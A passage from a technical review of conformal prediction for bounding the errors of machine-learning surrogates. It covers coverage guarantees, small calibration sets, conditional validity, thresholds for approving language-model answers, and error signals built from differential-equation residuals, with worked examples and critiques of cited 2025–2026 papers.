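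Coverage was lower than average in the fifth of cases with the highest values of a setting that controls compression. In these cases, the fixed margins covered the drive bunch's dispersion only 62% of the time horizontally and 73% vertically. The adaptive margins raised this to 80% and 82%, still below the target.

Wu and colleagues also show that margins can cover too few cases if the calibration cases are too close to the training cases. In their validation set, which was left over from training, 62% of the simulations shared their injector settings with a training simulation. Margins calibrated on this set covered only 80% to 91% of cases with new settings.

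### An uninformative signal

An error signal that is 0 everywhere still gives a valid bound, and so does any other constant c. The additive bound subtracts c during calibration and adds it back afterwards, so the limit is the k-th smallest true error in the calibration set. The ratio bound divides by c and then multiplies by it, which gives the same limit. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) introduces conformal prediction with a special case of this, an uncertainty model that assumes every prediction is perfect.

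Suppose the 18th smallest of the engineer's 19 true errors is 0.80. With a constant signal, every new input has an upper limit of 0.80 at the 90% level. With the original signal, an input with an approximate error of 0.20 had an upper limit of 0.37, and one with an approximate error of 0.60 had an upper limit of 0.77. If the second smallest true error is 0.06, the constant signal also gives every input a lower limit of 0.06. Her tolerance of 0.25 lies between these two limits, so she can neither dismiss an input nor certify a failure, and she has to send every input to the solver.

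A reported coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that an error signal is useful. A better test is to compare its limits with those from a constant. The fixed margins at FACET-II serve as the constant because they do not depend on the settings. Compared with these margins, the limits that used the extra information were only slightly better for the distance between bunches but much better for the peak current.

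### Errors that are only right or wrong

Sometimes the true error can take only two values. For example, an answer to a factual question may be either right (e = 0) or wrong (e = 1), while ê is a judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that it is wrong. Any upper limit on e below 1 then implies that the answer is right, so a limit of 0.7 is equivalent to a limit of 0.2. A limit of 1 or more is uninformative because e can never exceed 1.

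Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of questions, and the calibration set is large enough to ignore rounding. The gap is −ê for a right answer and 1 − ê for a wrong one, so the right answers fill the lower 95% of the sorted list. At α = 0.1, q is the gap of a right answer and cannot be positive. The limit ê + q is then below 1 for practically every input, so the bound implies that nearly all answers are right. This is correct for 95% of answers, so the guarantee holds, but the bound identifies none of the errors.

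If the model is wrong on 30% of questions, the additive bound requires rejecting some answers, but it still allows wrong answers to be approved on up to 10% of all questions, a third of the model's errors. The bound limits only the probability that an answer is both approved and wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) deliberately controls this probability, which it calls the confident-error rate, for language models that may decline to answer. This is a reasonable target if the harm depends on the total number of wrong answers approved, but a poor test of whether a signal detects errors.

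The evaluator can set a threshold on ê to control the false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that she approves. She sorts the approximate errors of only the m wrong answers in the calibration set, rounds α(m + 1) down to a whole number j, and approves a new answer if its approximate error is below the j-th smallest value. With 39 wrong answers and α = 0.1, j is 4. A new wrong answer is approved only if its approximate error is among the four lowest of the 40, including its own, which by exchangeability has a probability of at most 10%.

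This requires at least nine wrong answers at α = 0.1, and with fewer the threshold approves nothing. A model that errs on 5% of questions produces nine wrong answers in about 180 questions and 39 in about 780. Right answers are easier to collect, and *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) sets its threshold on them. That guarantees approval for a chosen share of right answers, but it does not limit the approval of wrong ones.

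When ê is a poor signal, this threshold rejects many right answers. If ê were random, a threshold that approved 10% of the wrong answers would also approve only about 10% of the right ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models as phishing detectors, also stresses that calibration sets an operating point and does not improve the ranking of the scores.

An evaluator can also set a tolerance and count any error beyond it as a failure. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, did this for networks that sharpen images from inside the body, using a second network to estimate the error at each pixel. They defined failure by a minimum image quality in decibels and chose a threshold on the estimated error to miss at most 10% or 5% of the failed pixels. They tested this on surgical images whose resolution they had doubled, with the minimum set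 at 22 decibels. At the 10% target, the threshold missed 10.8% of failures and flagged 2.7% of the average image. At the 5% target, it missed 5.3% and flagged 4.0%. The misses may have slightly exceeded the targets because the many calibration pixels came from only about ten videos, and pixels from one video resemble each other.

A low false-approval rate does not ensure that most approved answers are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the threshold approves five of them. If it approves 400 answers overall, 1.25% of those are wrong, but if it approves only 20, 25% are wrong. Users who see only approved answers will usually care more about this percentage. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) controls the expected share of wrong answers among those approved when selecting trustworthy outputs, with radiology reports as one application.

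*COIN* (2025) and *I-CALM* (2026) instead look for a threshold that keeps the error rate among approved answers below a target with high probability over calibration sets. *I-CALM* fixes 101 candidate thresholds in advance, computes an upper confidence limit on that error rate for each, and selects the most permissive threshold that meets the target.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives the number of approved calibration answers that such a test needs for ten thresholds and a total failure probability of 10%, which allows each threshold a 1% failure probability. If the true error rate among approved answers were above the 10% target, the probability that m approved answers are all correct would be below 0.9 to the power m. This bound first falls below 1% at m = 44, so the test needs at least 44 approved answers, all correct. For targets of 15%, 20% and 30%, the minimum is 29,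 21 and 13. Testing 101 thresholds with the same total failure probability would raise the minimum for the 10% target to 66. Any mistake among the approved answers raises these minimums.

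## What the stated coverage averages over

When a bound is said to hold with 90% probability, the 90% is the probability that it holds for a single new input, averaged over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn and all the inputs she might meet. The guarantee does not support applying that figure to the margin she has just computed or to the wing section she is analyzing, though she will probably do so.

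### The margin from one calibration set

The engineer's 19 calibration gaps gave a margin of 0.17 at α = 0.1. The actual coverage of this margin is the share of all possible inputs whose gap is at most 0.17, a fixed number that she does not know. With 19 other inputs, she would have gotten a different margin and a different coverage.

If she draws the inputs independently and no two gaps are equal, this coverage has the same distribution for every model and every error signal. Each gap has a percentile among all possible gaps, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the n percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed. The margin is the k-th smallest gap, so its coverage is the k-th smallest percentile, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The mean is c = k/(n + 1), the coverage found in the earlier proof, and the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)/(n + 2)).

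The chance of an unlucky margin follows from a count. The coverage is below some level c exactly when at least k of the n calibration gaps have percentiles below c, so

P(coverage < c) = P(at least k successes in n independent trials with success probability c).

For α = 0.1 this gives:

| Calibration inputs | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
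| 19 | 18 | 0.066 | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.030 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.009 | below 0.01% |

With 19 calibration inputs, the margin covers less than 90% of new inputs in 42% of calibration draws and less than 80% in 8% of draws. Ties can only raise the coverage.

This result requires independent draws, whereas the average coverage requires only exchangeability. Suppose an archive contains 20 wing sections and the engineer measures 19 of them at random. The 20 gaps are exchangeable, so the bound for the last section holds with 90% probability. But only one input remains, so any particular margin covers either 100% or 0% of the remaining inputs. If she draws 200 inputs from an archive of 5,000, the draws are close to independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) studies how far the realized coverage departs from the Beta distribution when the calibration cases depend on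 each other or the new inputs come from another distribution.

Full conformal prediction, which refits the error predictor for every supposed value, lacks this protection even when the draws are independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, in a large sample, roughly a fraction α of calibration sets produce bounds that fail on practically every new input. Average coverage is still 90% because the other sets produce bounds that practically always hold. They designed the score to fail this way, and ordinary scores may behave much better, but the general guarantee does not rule out such failures.

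An evaluator can check a margin on further inputs with known true errors, but this check is also noisy. With 200 test inputs, the measured coverage varies around the actual coverage with a standard deviation of about 0.021. For a margin from 100 calibration inputs, calibration and test-set noise together give a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a measured coverage of 86% does not indicate a problem. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), a study of models built from polynomials, treats test-set noise as negligible only with about a million test points or more.

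### Choosing a rank for high confidence

To make a claim about the particular margin she has computed, the engineer has to state both a minimum coverage and the confidence that the margin reaches it. For 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage, she sets c = 0.9 in the formula above and takes the smallest k for which the probability is at most 5%. With 100 calibration inputs, she uses the 96th score instead of the 91st, and with 1,000 she uses the 916th instead of the 901st.

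If the largest score does not reach the required coverage with the required confidence, no finite bound does. With n inputs, the largest score has coverage below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. The engineer has only 19 inputs, so she must lower either the 90% coverage or the 95% confidence. If she keeps the confidence at 95%, she can claim at least 85.4% coverage for the largest gap, 0.24, and at least 77.4% for the margin of 0.17.

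*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, published in late 2025, proposes this choice of rank as a remedy for small samples and supplies software for it. With 100 calibration points and the usual rank, nearly half of all margins have coverage below the nominal 90%, and about a tenth are below 86%. The remedy makes such margins rare but widens the typical margin. In the paper's example, the errors follow half of a bell curve, and for such errors moving from the 91st to the 96th score widens the typical margin by about a fifth.

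The paper claims useful intervals for a calibration set of any size, but the set needs at least 29 scores. One of its equations also sets the probability that coverage falls short to the confidence level, 95%, when the stated guarantee requires 5%. Anyone who used the equation as written would select the 86th of 100 scores.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gave an earlier binomial condition of this kind. It also gave a simpler recipe that requires n to exceed ln(1/δ)/(2α²), where δ is the permitted chance that coverage falls short. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 150 inputs, five times the exact minimum.

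### Coverage at one input

More calibration data brings the overall coverage close to 90% but does not make it equal across different kinds of cases. Suppose 80% of wing sections operate well below the speed of sound and 20% operate close to it. If a bound covers 97.5% of the slow cases and 60% of the fast ones, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, but the bound fails 40% of the time for an engineer who works only on fast aircraft.

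A user would prefer a bound that holds with 90% probability at every input. Coverage at an input x is the probability that the bound holds given that the new input is x. A solver returns the same answer every time, so the gap at x is fixed and the only randomness comes from the draw of the calibration set. With human ratings, the true error at x can also vary.

If the inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every distribution and still give useful bounds. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) credits this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, and a later paper by Barber and co-authors is also commonly cited for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version in which any method with this guarantee must, at each input, return an infinite upper limit with probability at least 1 − α. At 90% coverage, such a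 method does no better than a rule that ignores the data and returns infinity 90% of the time.

The proof takes any wing section x and any error y, and compares two distributions that are hard to tell apart from a calibration set. In the first, inputs vary continuously, so the probability of drawing exactly x is zero. The second is the same except that, with a tiny probability ε, the input is exactly x and its true error is y. The guarantee applies to the second distribution too, so the bound at x must be at least y with probability at least 1 − α. But the probability that n calibration inputs include this special case is at most nε, which is 0.01% for 100 inputs and an ε of one in a million. Without the special case, the data look the same under both distributions, so under the first the bound at x must also be at least y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we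 like and y as large as we like, the bound at x under the first distribution must be infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

The conclusion holds even for smooth, well-behaved distributions, because a method that must remain valid if the error has a hidden spike has to allow for one at every input. Using a repeatable solver does not remove this limitation, since the altered distribution also has a single error at each input. An evaluator can avoid it only by assuming something about how the error varies or by accepting a weaker guarantee than coverage at every input.

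### Groups fixed in advance

The proof relies on an input that never appears in the calibration set, so it does not apply to a group that appears there many times. In group-wise, or Mondrian, conformal prediction, the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, computes a separate margin for each from its own calibration cases, and applies to each new input the margin of its group. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the original coverage proof applies and each group has at least 90% coverage. The evaluator has to fix the groups without looking at the calibration data.

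The groups may also depend on the outcome. For example, the threshold in the previous section that limits the approval of wrong answers uses only the wrong answers in the calibration set.

Each group needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for a finite 90% bound, and the fewer it has, the more its margin varies. If 200 calibration cases are divided equally among ten groups, each margin has about a 7% chance of covering less than 80% of its group. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 51%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* recommends its adjusted rank for this situation, but each group would need at least 29 cases, rather than 20, for 95% confidence in 90% coverage.

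A bound can also protect groups that nobody has named in advance, though only crudely. If a bound fails on at most 1% of all inputs, it can't fail on more than 10% of any group that makes up at least a tenth of them. A 99% bound therefore guarantees 90% coverage in every such group, but it covers the difficult groups by widening the limits for everybody.

### Calibrating locally

Groups have sharp boundaries, and you need many more of them as the input gains dimensions. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* replaces the groups with a correction that varies smoothly. The paper tests a neural network that predicts scattering amplitudes, which determine how often particle collisions produce a given outcome. In the main example, a collision produces a Z boson and a gluon, and the error varies mostly with their combined mass, measured in GeV.

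In the version based on ratios, the procedure, called FALCON, has four steps:

1. Choose ten probe regions at equal distances along the mass axis, and compute the true amplitude at 100 fresh points in each.
2. Compute a conformal quantile of e/ê in each region, where ê is the network's own estimate of its error.
3. Draw straight lines between the ten quantiles to obtain a correction factor c(x) for every mass.
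4. On 5,000 separate calibration points, use the score e/(c(x) · ê(x)) to compute a single quantile q.

The resulting limit is e(x) ≤ q · c(x) · ê(x). The last step restores the usual overall guarantee because the fresh points determine c(x) before calibration. Using the interpolated quantiles directly would not provide it. A second version adds a correction to the quantile regression limits instead of multiplying.

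The researchers aimed for 68% coverage and tested on 600,000 points. Every conformal method reached the target overall, but ordinary calibration lowered coverage at high masses. The uncorrected network's intervals were too wide at low masses, where most of the data lie, so calibration shrank all the intervals, including those at high masses that were already too narrow. FALCON's coverage stayed close to 68% across the mass range until the data became sparse, with fluctuations of about ten percentage points around 800 GeV. For a harder process with two gluons, coverage from quantile regression fell below 20% at high masses, while FALCON's stayed within about ten points of the target over most of the range.

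These results are measurements, and the local coverage is not guaranteed. The team showed this by adding noise that peaked sharply at 200 GeV, between probe regions centred at about 132 and 247 GeV. Coverage stayed at 68% when the peak was wide enough to affect both regions, but fell to about 40% at the peak when it was narrower than the distance between them. This is a practical example of the hidden spike in the impossibility proof. More closely spaced regions would detect narrower peaks, but each needs about a hundred more true amplitudes, and local coverage became erratic with only ten points per region. The approach also requires the evaluator to be able to obtain true errors at any input she chooses, which is easier with a simulator than with a panel of raters.

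### Confident mistakes

Local corrections and variable-width scores both help most when difficult inputs can be recognized from something observable. *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* (2026) looked for errors that can't be recognized this way. The study used galaxies observed by two telescopes or surveys. A neural network turned each observation into a list of numbers, and a simple regression predicted one observation's list from the other's. The true error was the distance between the predicted and actual lists. A second regression, fitted on separate data, predicted this error from the input observation alone, and its prediction was the approximate error.

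For one pair of surveys, predicted and true errors had rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.42 across the networks tested. For the largest network designed for astronomy, a constant margin set for 90% coverage covered only 86.3% of the quarter of objects with the highest predicted errors. Scaling the margin by the predicted error raised coverage of these objects to 90.5%. For another pair of surveys, the correlations were near zero and scaling did not consistently help.

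The authors then picked out objects with a low predicted error but a large true one, which they call silent failures, and compared them with matched objects for which both errors were low. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups did not differ significantly in brightness, apparent size or distance to the nearest neighbour. The authors acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal a difference. For now, an astronomer can identify silent failures only where both errors are known, which rules out new images. Checking coverage by predicted difficulty does not help either, because the group with low predicted errors may have 90% coverage as a whole while its failures all belong to some type of object that nobody has separated out.

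### Testing for uneven coverage

If the groups are known, the evaluator can measure coverage in each of them on held-out data. For unknown groups, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, use a classifier to estimate coverage for each input. They calibrate on half of the data, apply the bounds to the other half and label each input there as covered or not covered. They then train the classifier to predict the label from the input, adjust its outputs to match observed frequencies and average the estimates over five random splits.

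Their summary figure, the Conditional Validity Index, is the average distance between estimated coverage and the target, and it is the sum of an undercoverage part and an overcoverage part. In the example with slow and fast wing sections, with a perfect classifier, estimated coverage would be 30 points below the target for 20% of the inputs and 7.5 points above it for the other 80%. Each part is then 0.06 and the index is 0.12, although overall coverage is exactly 90%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* instead proposes the variance of coverage across inputs, which is 0.0225 here (a standard deviation of 15 points).

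Such a test detects only what the classifier can learn. Zhou and colleagues concede that estimating coverage at each input may, in general, be as hard as learning the whole distribution of outcomes. The index misses a narrow spike that contains no held-out inputs. Random errors in the estimated coverage raise the index even if the real coverage is uniform, because the index averages absolute distances. A high index is therefore a reason to examine the inputs where the classifier expects failures, but a low index does not guarantee coverage at every input.

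### Many inputs at once

A margin with exactly 90% coverage will eventually fail if the engineer keeps using it. Over 20 independent inputs, two bounds fail on average, and the chance that all 20 hold is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

With a small calibration set the failures also cluster, because all the bounds share one margin. If the engineer applies her procedure to 20 new inputs, all the bounds hold only if the two largest of the 39 calibration and new gaps both belong to the calibration set, which has probability 19/39 × 18/38, or about 23%. That is higher than the 12% that independent failures would give, but when the margin happens to be small, more of the bounds fail together.

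Covering a whole batch at once requires a wider margin. If the margin is the largest of n calibration gaps, all m new bounds hold with probability n/(n + m), the chance that the largest of all n + m gaps is a calibration gap. A joint guarantee of 90% for 20 inputs therefore takes 180 calibration inputs. For a search over a million candidates, it would take nine million, more than the million measurements needed to check every candidate directly. The practical option is to use ordinary 90% bounds, which would fail on about 100,000 candidates, and possibly more if the search drifts towards inputs with poor coverage.

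### The average error

Someone comparing two models may need only their average errors over a large population, not a bound for each input. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and co-workers proposed in 2023, can estimate these averages from many approximate errors and a few true ones. To estimate an average, it adds the mean gap from the calibration sample to the mean approximate error over the whole population, which corrects the bias in the approximate errors.

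Suppose the approximate errors of 10,000 wing sections average 0.25. The engineer's 19 gaps average 0.033, so she estimates the average true error at 0.283. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.084, which gives an approximate 90% interval of ±0.033, or 0.25 to 0.32. With only 19 cases, this interval assumes that the mean gap roughly follows a bell curve. If she had used only the 19 true errors, and their standard deviation had been 0.3, the interval would have been ±0.12.

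The margin for a single input was 0.17, about five times as wide as the margin for the average. More data would widen this difference, because the uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the conformal margin settles at the 0.9 quantile of the gap. However, the average does not show how large the error is on an individual input. A model with an error of 0.2 everywhere has the same average error as one that is perfect on 80% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest.

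*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the average true error from the individual bounds. If all errors lie within a range of width M, the average true error is at most the average bound plus M times the bound's actual failure rate, because a bound that fails falls short of the error by at most M. The failure rate enters this limit only once, however many inputs there are, so the problem with large batches does not arise.

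For the engineer, with errors between 0 and 1, the average bound is 0.42, and a failure rate of 10% raises the limit to 0.52. But the formula requires the failure rate of her particular margin, and with 19 calibration inputs she can be 95% confident only that this rate is below 22.6%. That raises the limit to about 0.65, compared with 0.32 from the direct method. Csillag and colleagues report results close to those of existing methods where both apply, which is plausible when the bounds are tight and rarely fail. They recommend their method mainly when the average must inherit some other property of the calibration, such as privacy for the patients whose records supplied the true values.

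## Error signals computed from physical equations

Computing each true error in a calibration set requires running the solver. If the model predicts the solution of a differential equation, the evaluator can also compute the residual, which measures how far the prediction is from satisfying the equation and is zero everywhere for an exact solution. This doesn't require a reference solution, so she can do it for as many inputs as she likes.

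### Computing the residual

The wave equation describes, for example, the height u of a vibrating membrane:

∂²u/∂t² = c² (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²).

The residual is the left side minus the right side. A network gives u only at the cells of a grid, so the evaluator approximates the derivatives by finite differences, which are weighted sums of neighbouring values. If the cells are a distance h apart, the bracket on the right is approximately

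(sum of the four neighbours − 4 × the central value) / h².

Gopakumar and colleagues apply these weights as a convolution, which slides one small table of weights across the grid. For a linear equation, the tables for the separate terms add up to one table, so a single convolution computes the entire residual. Machine-learning libraries have highly optimized code for convolutions, and it ran about 1,000 times faster than the same calculation in NumPy, a standard numerical library.

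Dividing by h² makes the residual sensitive to noise. With h = 0.1, an error of 0.005 in one cell changes the residual there by 4 × 0.005/0.01 = 2. The same error in every cell has no effect, because the five weights sum to zero. A prediction that is too high by a constant amount everywhere and at all times therefore satisfies the wave equation exactly. Only the initial or boundary conditions can reveal such an error. Gopakumar and colleagues leave both out of their main experiments, but they show that the same method can calibrate the residual of a boundary condition.

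### Calibrating without a reference

Their procedure is split conformal prediction with the size of the residual as the score:

1. Draw initial conditions at random from the range of interest and run the network on each.
2. Compute the absolute residual in every cell of every prediction.
3. Find the conformal quantile q of these values.
4. For a new prediction, check whether the residual lies between −q and q.

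The true error appears nowhere in these steps, so the calibration set consists only of network runs.

In the per-cell version, each cell has its own limit, q. The network for the wave equation predicts 20 time steps on a 64 × 64 grid, which makes 81,920 cells, and the researchers calibrated the limits on 1,000 runs. At the 90% level, a new prediction exceeds the limits in about 8,000 cells on average. This version can show where a prediction violates the equation unusually strongly, but it can't be used to accept or reject the prediction as a whole.

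The whole-domain version bounds the residual in every cell at once. It divides the residual in each cell by σ, the standard deviation of the calibration residuals there, and takes the largest result over all cells as the score of the run. With 90% probability, the residual of a new prediction then stays within ±qσ in every cell. The evaluator accepts a prediction that meets this condition and sends any other to the solver. The band is wider, by a factor of about 50 in a test on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. Strictly speaking, taking σ from the calibration runs breaks the rule that the score must be fixed before calibration. This should hardly matter with 1,000 runs, and the evaluator can avoid it by computing σ from separate runs, which take little compute.

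The main comparison used the wave equation, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and the magnetohydrodynamic equations for electrically conducting fluids, with a target coverage of 95%. "Shifted" inputs are initial conditions from outside the range used in training.

| Equations | Coverage, usual inputs | Coverage, shifted inputs | Solution error on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 95.5% | 95.4% | about 140 times larger |
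| Navier–Stokes | 95.4% | 95.6% | about 35 times larger |
| Magnetohydrodynamic | 95.5% | 95.7% | about 21 times larger |

The check raised the evaluation time from 25 to 34 seconds for Navier–Stokes and from 40 to 82 seconds for magnetohydrodynamics, which involves five equations. An ensemble took 147 and 235 seconds, respectively, and needed about five times as much training.

### What the band covers

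The guarantee applies only to the residual of a new prediction, not to its distance from the true solution. In the table, the solution error grows enormously while the coverage hardly changes. Gopakumar and colleagues do not state whether they recalibrated for the shifted inputs, which would widen the bands to fit the worse predictions, but they very probably did. A conventional band, calibrated on the error itself, also kept its coverage at 95.6% for the wave equation, even though the errors were 140 times larger than usual. That would be very unlikely if the band had been calibrated on the usual errors.

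The acceptance rule is therefore relative to the model. At the 90% level, it accepts about 90% of a model's predictions, however bad the model is. The researchers illustrate this with a well-trained and a badly trained network for the same equation. Both networks' bands have the right coverage, but the badly trained network's band is much wider. They suggest judging whether a width is acceptable by applying the same finite differences to one numerical simulation, which shows how large the residual of a good solution is on that grid. This seems sensible, though it requires running that simulation.

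The conformal step also adds less here than in earlier sections, because the evaluator can compute a new prediction's residual exactly, even though she can't see its true error. She can use the limit q only to judge whether that residual is unusual for this model.

Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that converting their bounds into physical quantities is difficult. In one of their applications, fusion reactor design, a network predicts the plasma's magnetic equilibrium from the coil arrangement 10,000 times faster than a solver. The band lets a designer discard equilibria that violate the governing equation. They don't report how many of the discarded equilibria were wrong or how many of the accepted ones were right.

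### How a small residual can hide a large error

On a grid, a linear differential equation becomes a system Au = b, where A is a known matrix, b is known and u is the solution. For a prediction û, the residual is

r = b − Aû = A(u − û), so the error is u − û = A⁻¹r.

The smallest singular value of A is the smallest factor by which A can change the length of a vector. If it is 0.01, then A⁻¹ can make a vector 100 times longer, so a residual of size 0.01 can correspond to an error of size 1.

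Suppose A multiplies the first component of a vector by 1 and the second by 0.01, and the true solution is (1, 1), so b = (1, 0.01).

| Prediction | Size of residual | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two predictions have equal residuals, although one has 100 times the error of the other. The prediction (0.5, 1) has 50 times the residual of (1, 0) but only half its error, so ranking these two by residual puts them in the wrong order.

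Differential equations behave similarly because derivatives amplify short ripples more than broad errors. Take −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u fixed at both ends. An error of ε sin(mπx) leaves a residual of m²π²ε sin(mπx). A single broad hump of height 0.1 (m = 1) and a fine ripple of height 0.001 (m = 10) therefore both leave a residual of height about 1. In the wave experiment, the network's output looked almost the same as the numerical solution, but its residual was noisy, while the numerical solution's residual was smooth. A noisy residual like this may come from ripples too small to matter, while a more serious broad error adds little to it.

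### Stability constants and true solutions

One way to bound the error using the residual is with a stability constant, a number C such that, for any prediction, the size of the error is at most C times the size of the residual. C is 1/0.01 = 100 for the linear system and 1/π², or about 0.1, for −u″ = f. An evaluator who knows C can multiply it by the size of the residual to bound the error without calibration. This bound holds for every input, including inputs that a search has selected.

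A useful C is hard to find. For nonlinear equations it may be unknown, and for equations that evolve in time it often grows exponentially with the length of the simulation. C also has to allow for the worst case. The prediction (0.99, 1) has an error of 0.01, but C only guarantees that the error is at most 1. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite a 2025 result by Hillebrecht and Unger that bounds the errors of some neural solvers in this way. They also cite an older method by Becker and Rannacher, which solves an additional equation to calculate how strongly each local residual affects a quantity of interest, such as lift. They point out that both methods require the residual to be zero at the exact solution.

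In practice, the true solution may have a nonzero residual. If the evaluator's version of the linear system has 0.02 instead of 0.01 in b, the prediction (1, 2) has a residual of zero and an error of 1, while the true solution has a residual of 0.01. Jabbary and Ghanavati call the residual of the true solution the residual floor. Their check for wing sections uses a coarse grid and leaves out part of the turbulence terms, so the floor is above zero. The version they analyze also omits the condition that air must stop at the wing's surface, so a uniform stream, as if there were no wing, has a residual of exactly zero.

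The other method measures true errors on a calibration set and compares them with the residual, using an additive or ratio score. It doesn't require a stability constant, and the residual floor may loosen the bound but can't invalidate it. In the linear example, the ratio of error to residual lies between 1 and 100. If nearly all predictions err in the first component, q will be close to 1, and the bound will be about 100 times tighter than the one from the stability constant. The failures that α permits will then be the errors in the second component. This method again requires the evaluator to compute true solutions, and the guarantee covers only inputs exchangeable with the calibration set.

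### How well residuals track errors

Such a bound can be tighter when the residual follows the error more closely. Jabbary and Ghanavati measured the rank correlations between the two mentioned at the beginning, 0.40 to 0.85, by comparing whole flow fields on familiar kinds of input. For their weakest network, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.31 on unfamiliar angles of attack but rose to 0.75 on an unfamiliar range of Reynolds numbers, which depend on speed and viscosity. On a second dataset, with smooth flow around circles, squares and rhombuses, the correlation averaged 0.77. Jabbary and Ghanavati suggest that the residual follows the error more closely there because the equations need no turbulence model, which is plausible.

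Within a single flow field, the residual is a much poorer guide to the error. The correlation between residual and error from cell to cell was only 0.17, and averaging over patches of 16 × 16 cells raised it to 0.32. This is a reason for caution when using per-cell residual maps to locate prediction errors.

A lower residual doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction either. In one experiment, a second network repeatedly corrected the weak network's output. After three rounds, the mean squared error of one velocity component had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54. The correlation between residual and error across cases still improved, from 0.42 to 0.65. A residual can thus rank different cases fairly well even if it rises as the error falls within each case. The experiment used only one trained network. With a stronger network, the procedure accepted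 a correction only if it did not raise the residual, and shrank it otherwise. This reduced the true error in 89% of cases, by a median of 5.8%, so the residual was still useful for rejecting bad corrections.

The calibrated bands were built from 100 cases with true solutions. The score was the error divided by the spread of several predictions, and it did not include the residual. With an ensemble of five networks, the multiplier q for pressure was about 2.3, and coverage averaged 89.9% over 20 random splits. With dropout, which gets a spread from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, the spread was so close to zero that q was about 1.6 billion. Coverage was still on target, but the band had practically the same width everywhere.

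They also found that the margin should be calibrated on the output the user finally receives. In a small test with 15 calibration cases, a correction step increased another network's pressure errors, and the old margin's coverage fell from 86% to 78%. Recalibrating on the corrected output raised it to 83%.

### Scaling a conventional score by the residual

Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, puts the residual inside the score. With R(x) for the residual, the score is e/(1 + λ|R(x)|), which gives the limit

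e(x) ≤ q · (1 + λ|R(x)|).

This score is a ratio with a constant in the denominator, so it is defined even when the residual is zero. The evaluator sets the number λ in advance to control how strongly the limit depends on the residual. With λ = 0, the limit is the same everywhere. The usual guarantee applies for any λ because calibration uses true solutions.

Chin tested this with 200 calibration cases and a target of 90%. For Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material, coverage was 90.0% with a constant margin, 90.1% with λ = 1 and 90.0% with λ = 5. The intervals were on average 4% wider than the constant ones with λ = 1 and 31% wider with λ = 5. Chin counts the variation in width as the benefit, measured by the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. This was 0.21 with λ = 1 and 0.64 with λ = 5. (The discussion gives 3.83 for the same problem, which doesn't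 match the table of results.)

Variation in interval width helps only if the intervals are wider where the errors are larger. The correlation between residual and error was 0.28 for Darcy flow, close to zero for a loaded beam and negative for heat conduction. The heat conduction intervals therefore tended to be wider where the errors were smaller, and their width varied the most, at 1.06. Their overall coverage was 91.2%, so a user who checked only that figure would not have noticed the problem. Chin sensibly recommends checking the sign of the correlation before deployment, but does not report coverage separately for easy and difficult regions. The evidence that the residual improves on a constant margin is therefore weak.

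### A withdrawn theorem on chained models

The paper also contains a theorem about chained networks, where one network's prediction is the next one's input. Chin withdrew the first version, published in June 2026, and replaced it. The theorem does not concern the residual-scaled score, so that score's guarantee is unaffected.

The second network is calibrated on true inputs but receives predicted ones in operation. The original theorem is false. It limited the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between these two input distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a counterexample, let x be uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and let the correct output of both stages be x itself. The first network wrongly returns 3 − x, which is also uniform between 1 and 2, so the distance is 0. The second network copies its input perfectly, so calibration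 on true inputs gives it a margin of 0. For x = 1.2, the chain returns 1.8 with no margin. It is wrong for every x except 1.5, so coverage is zero.

The inputs look right as a group, but each is paired with the wrong answer. The corrected theorem therefore uses the distance between the joint distributions of input and correct answer. A second part bounds this distance using the first network's average error, provided that a small change in the input changes the distribution of the answer only slightly. A deterministic solver generally doesn't meet this condition, so the second part gives no useful bound for it. Two slightly different inputs can give two different answers with certainty, and the distance between the distributions of those answers is then 1.

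Chin also repeated the experiment behind the theorem. A network that computes deformation from temperature had a coverage of 84.9% with true temperatures and 26.7% with temperatures predicted by another network. The first version of the experiment had used random noise of the same overall size in place of the prediction errors, and coverage had fallen by only 5.7 percentage points. Real errors are concentrated in certain regions, and noise spread evenly over the grid does not reproduce their effect.

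### Calibrating on an upper bound

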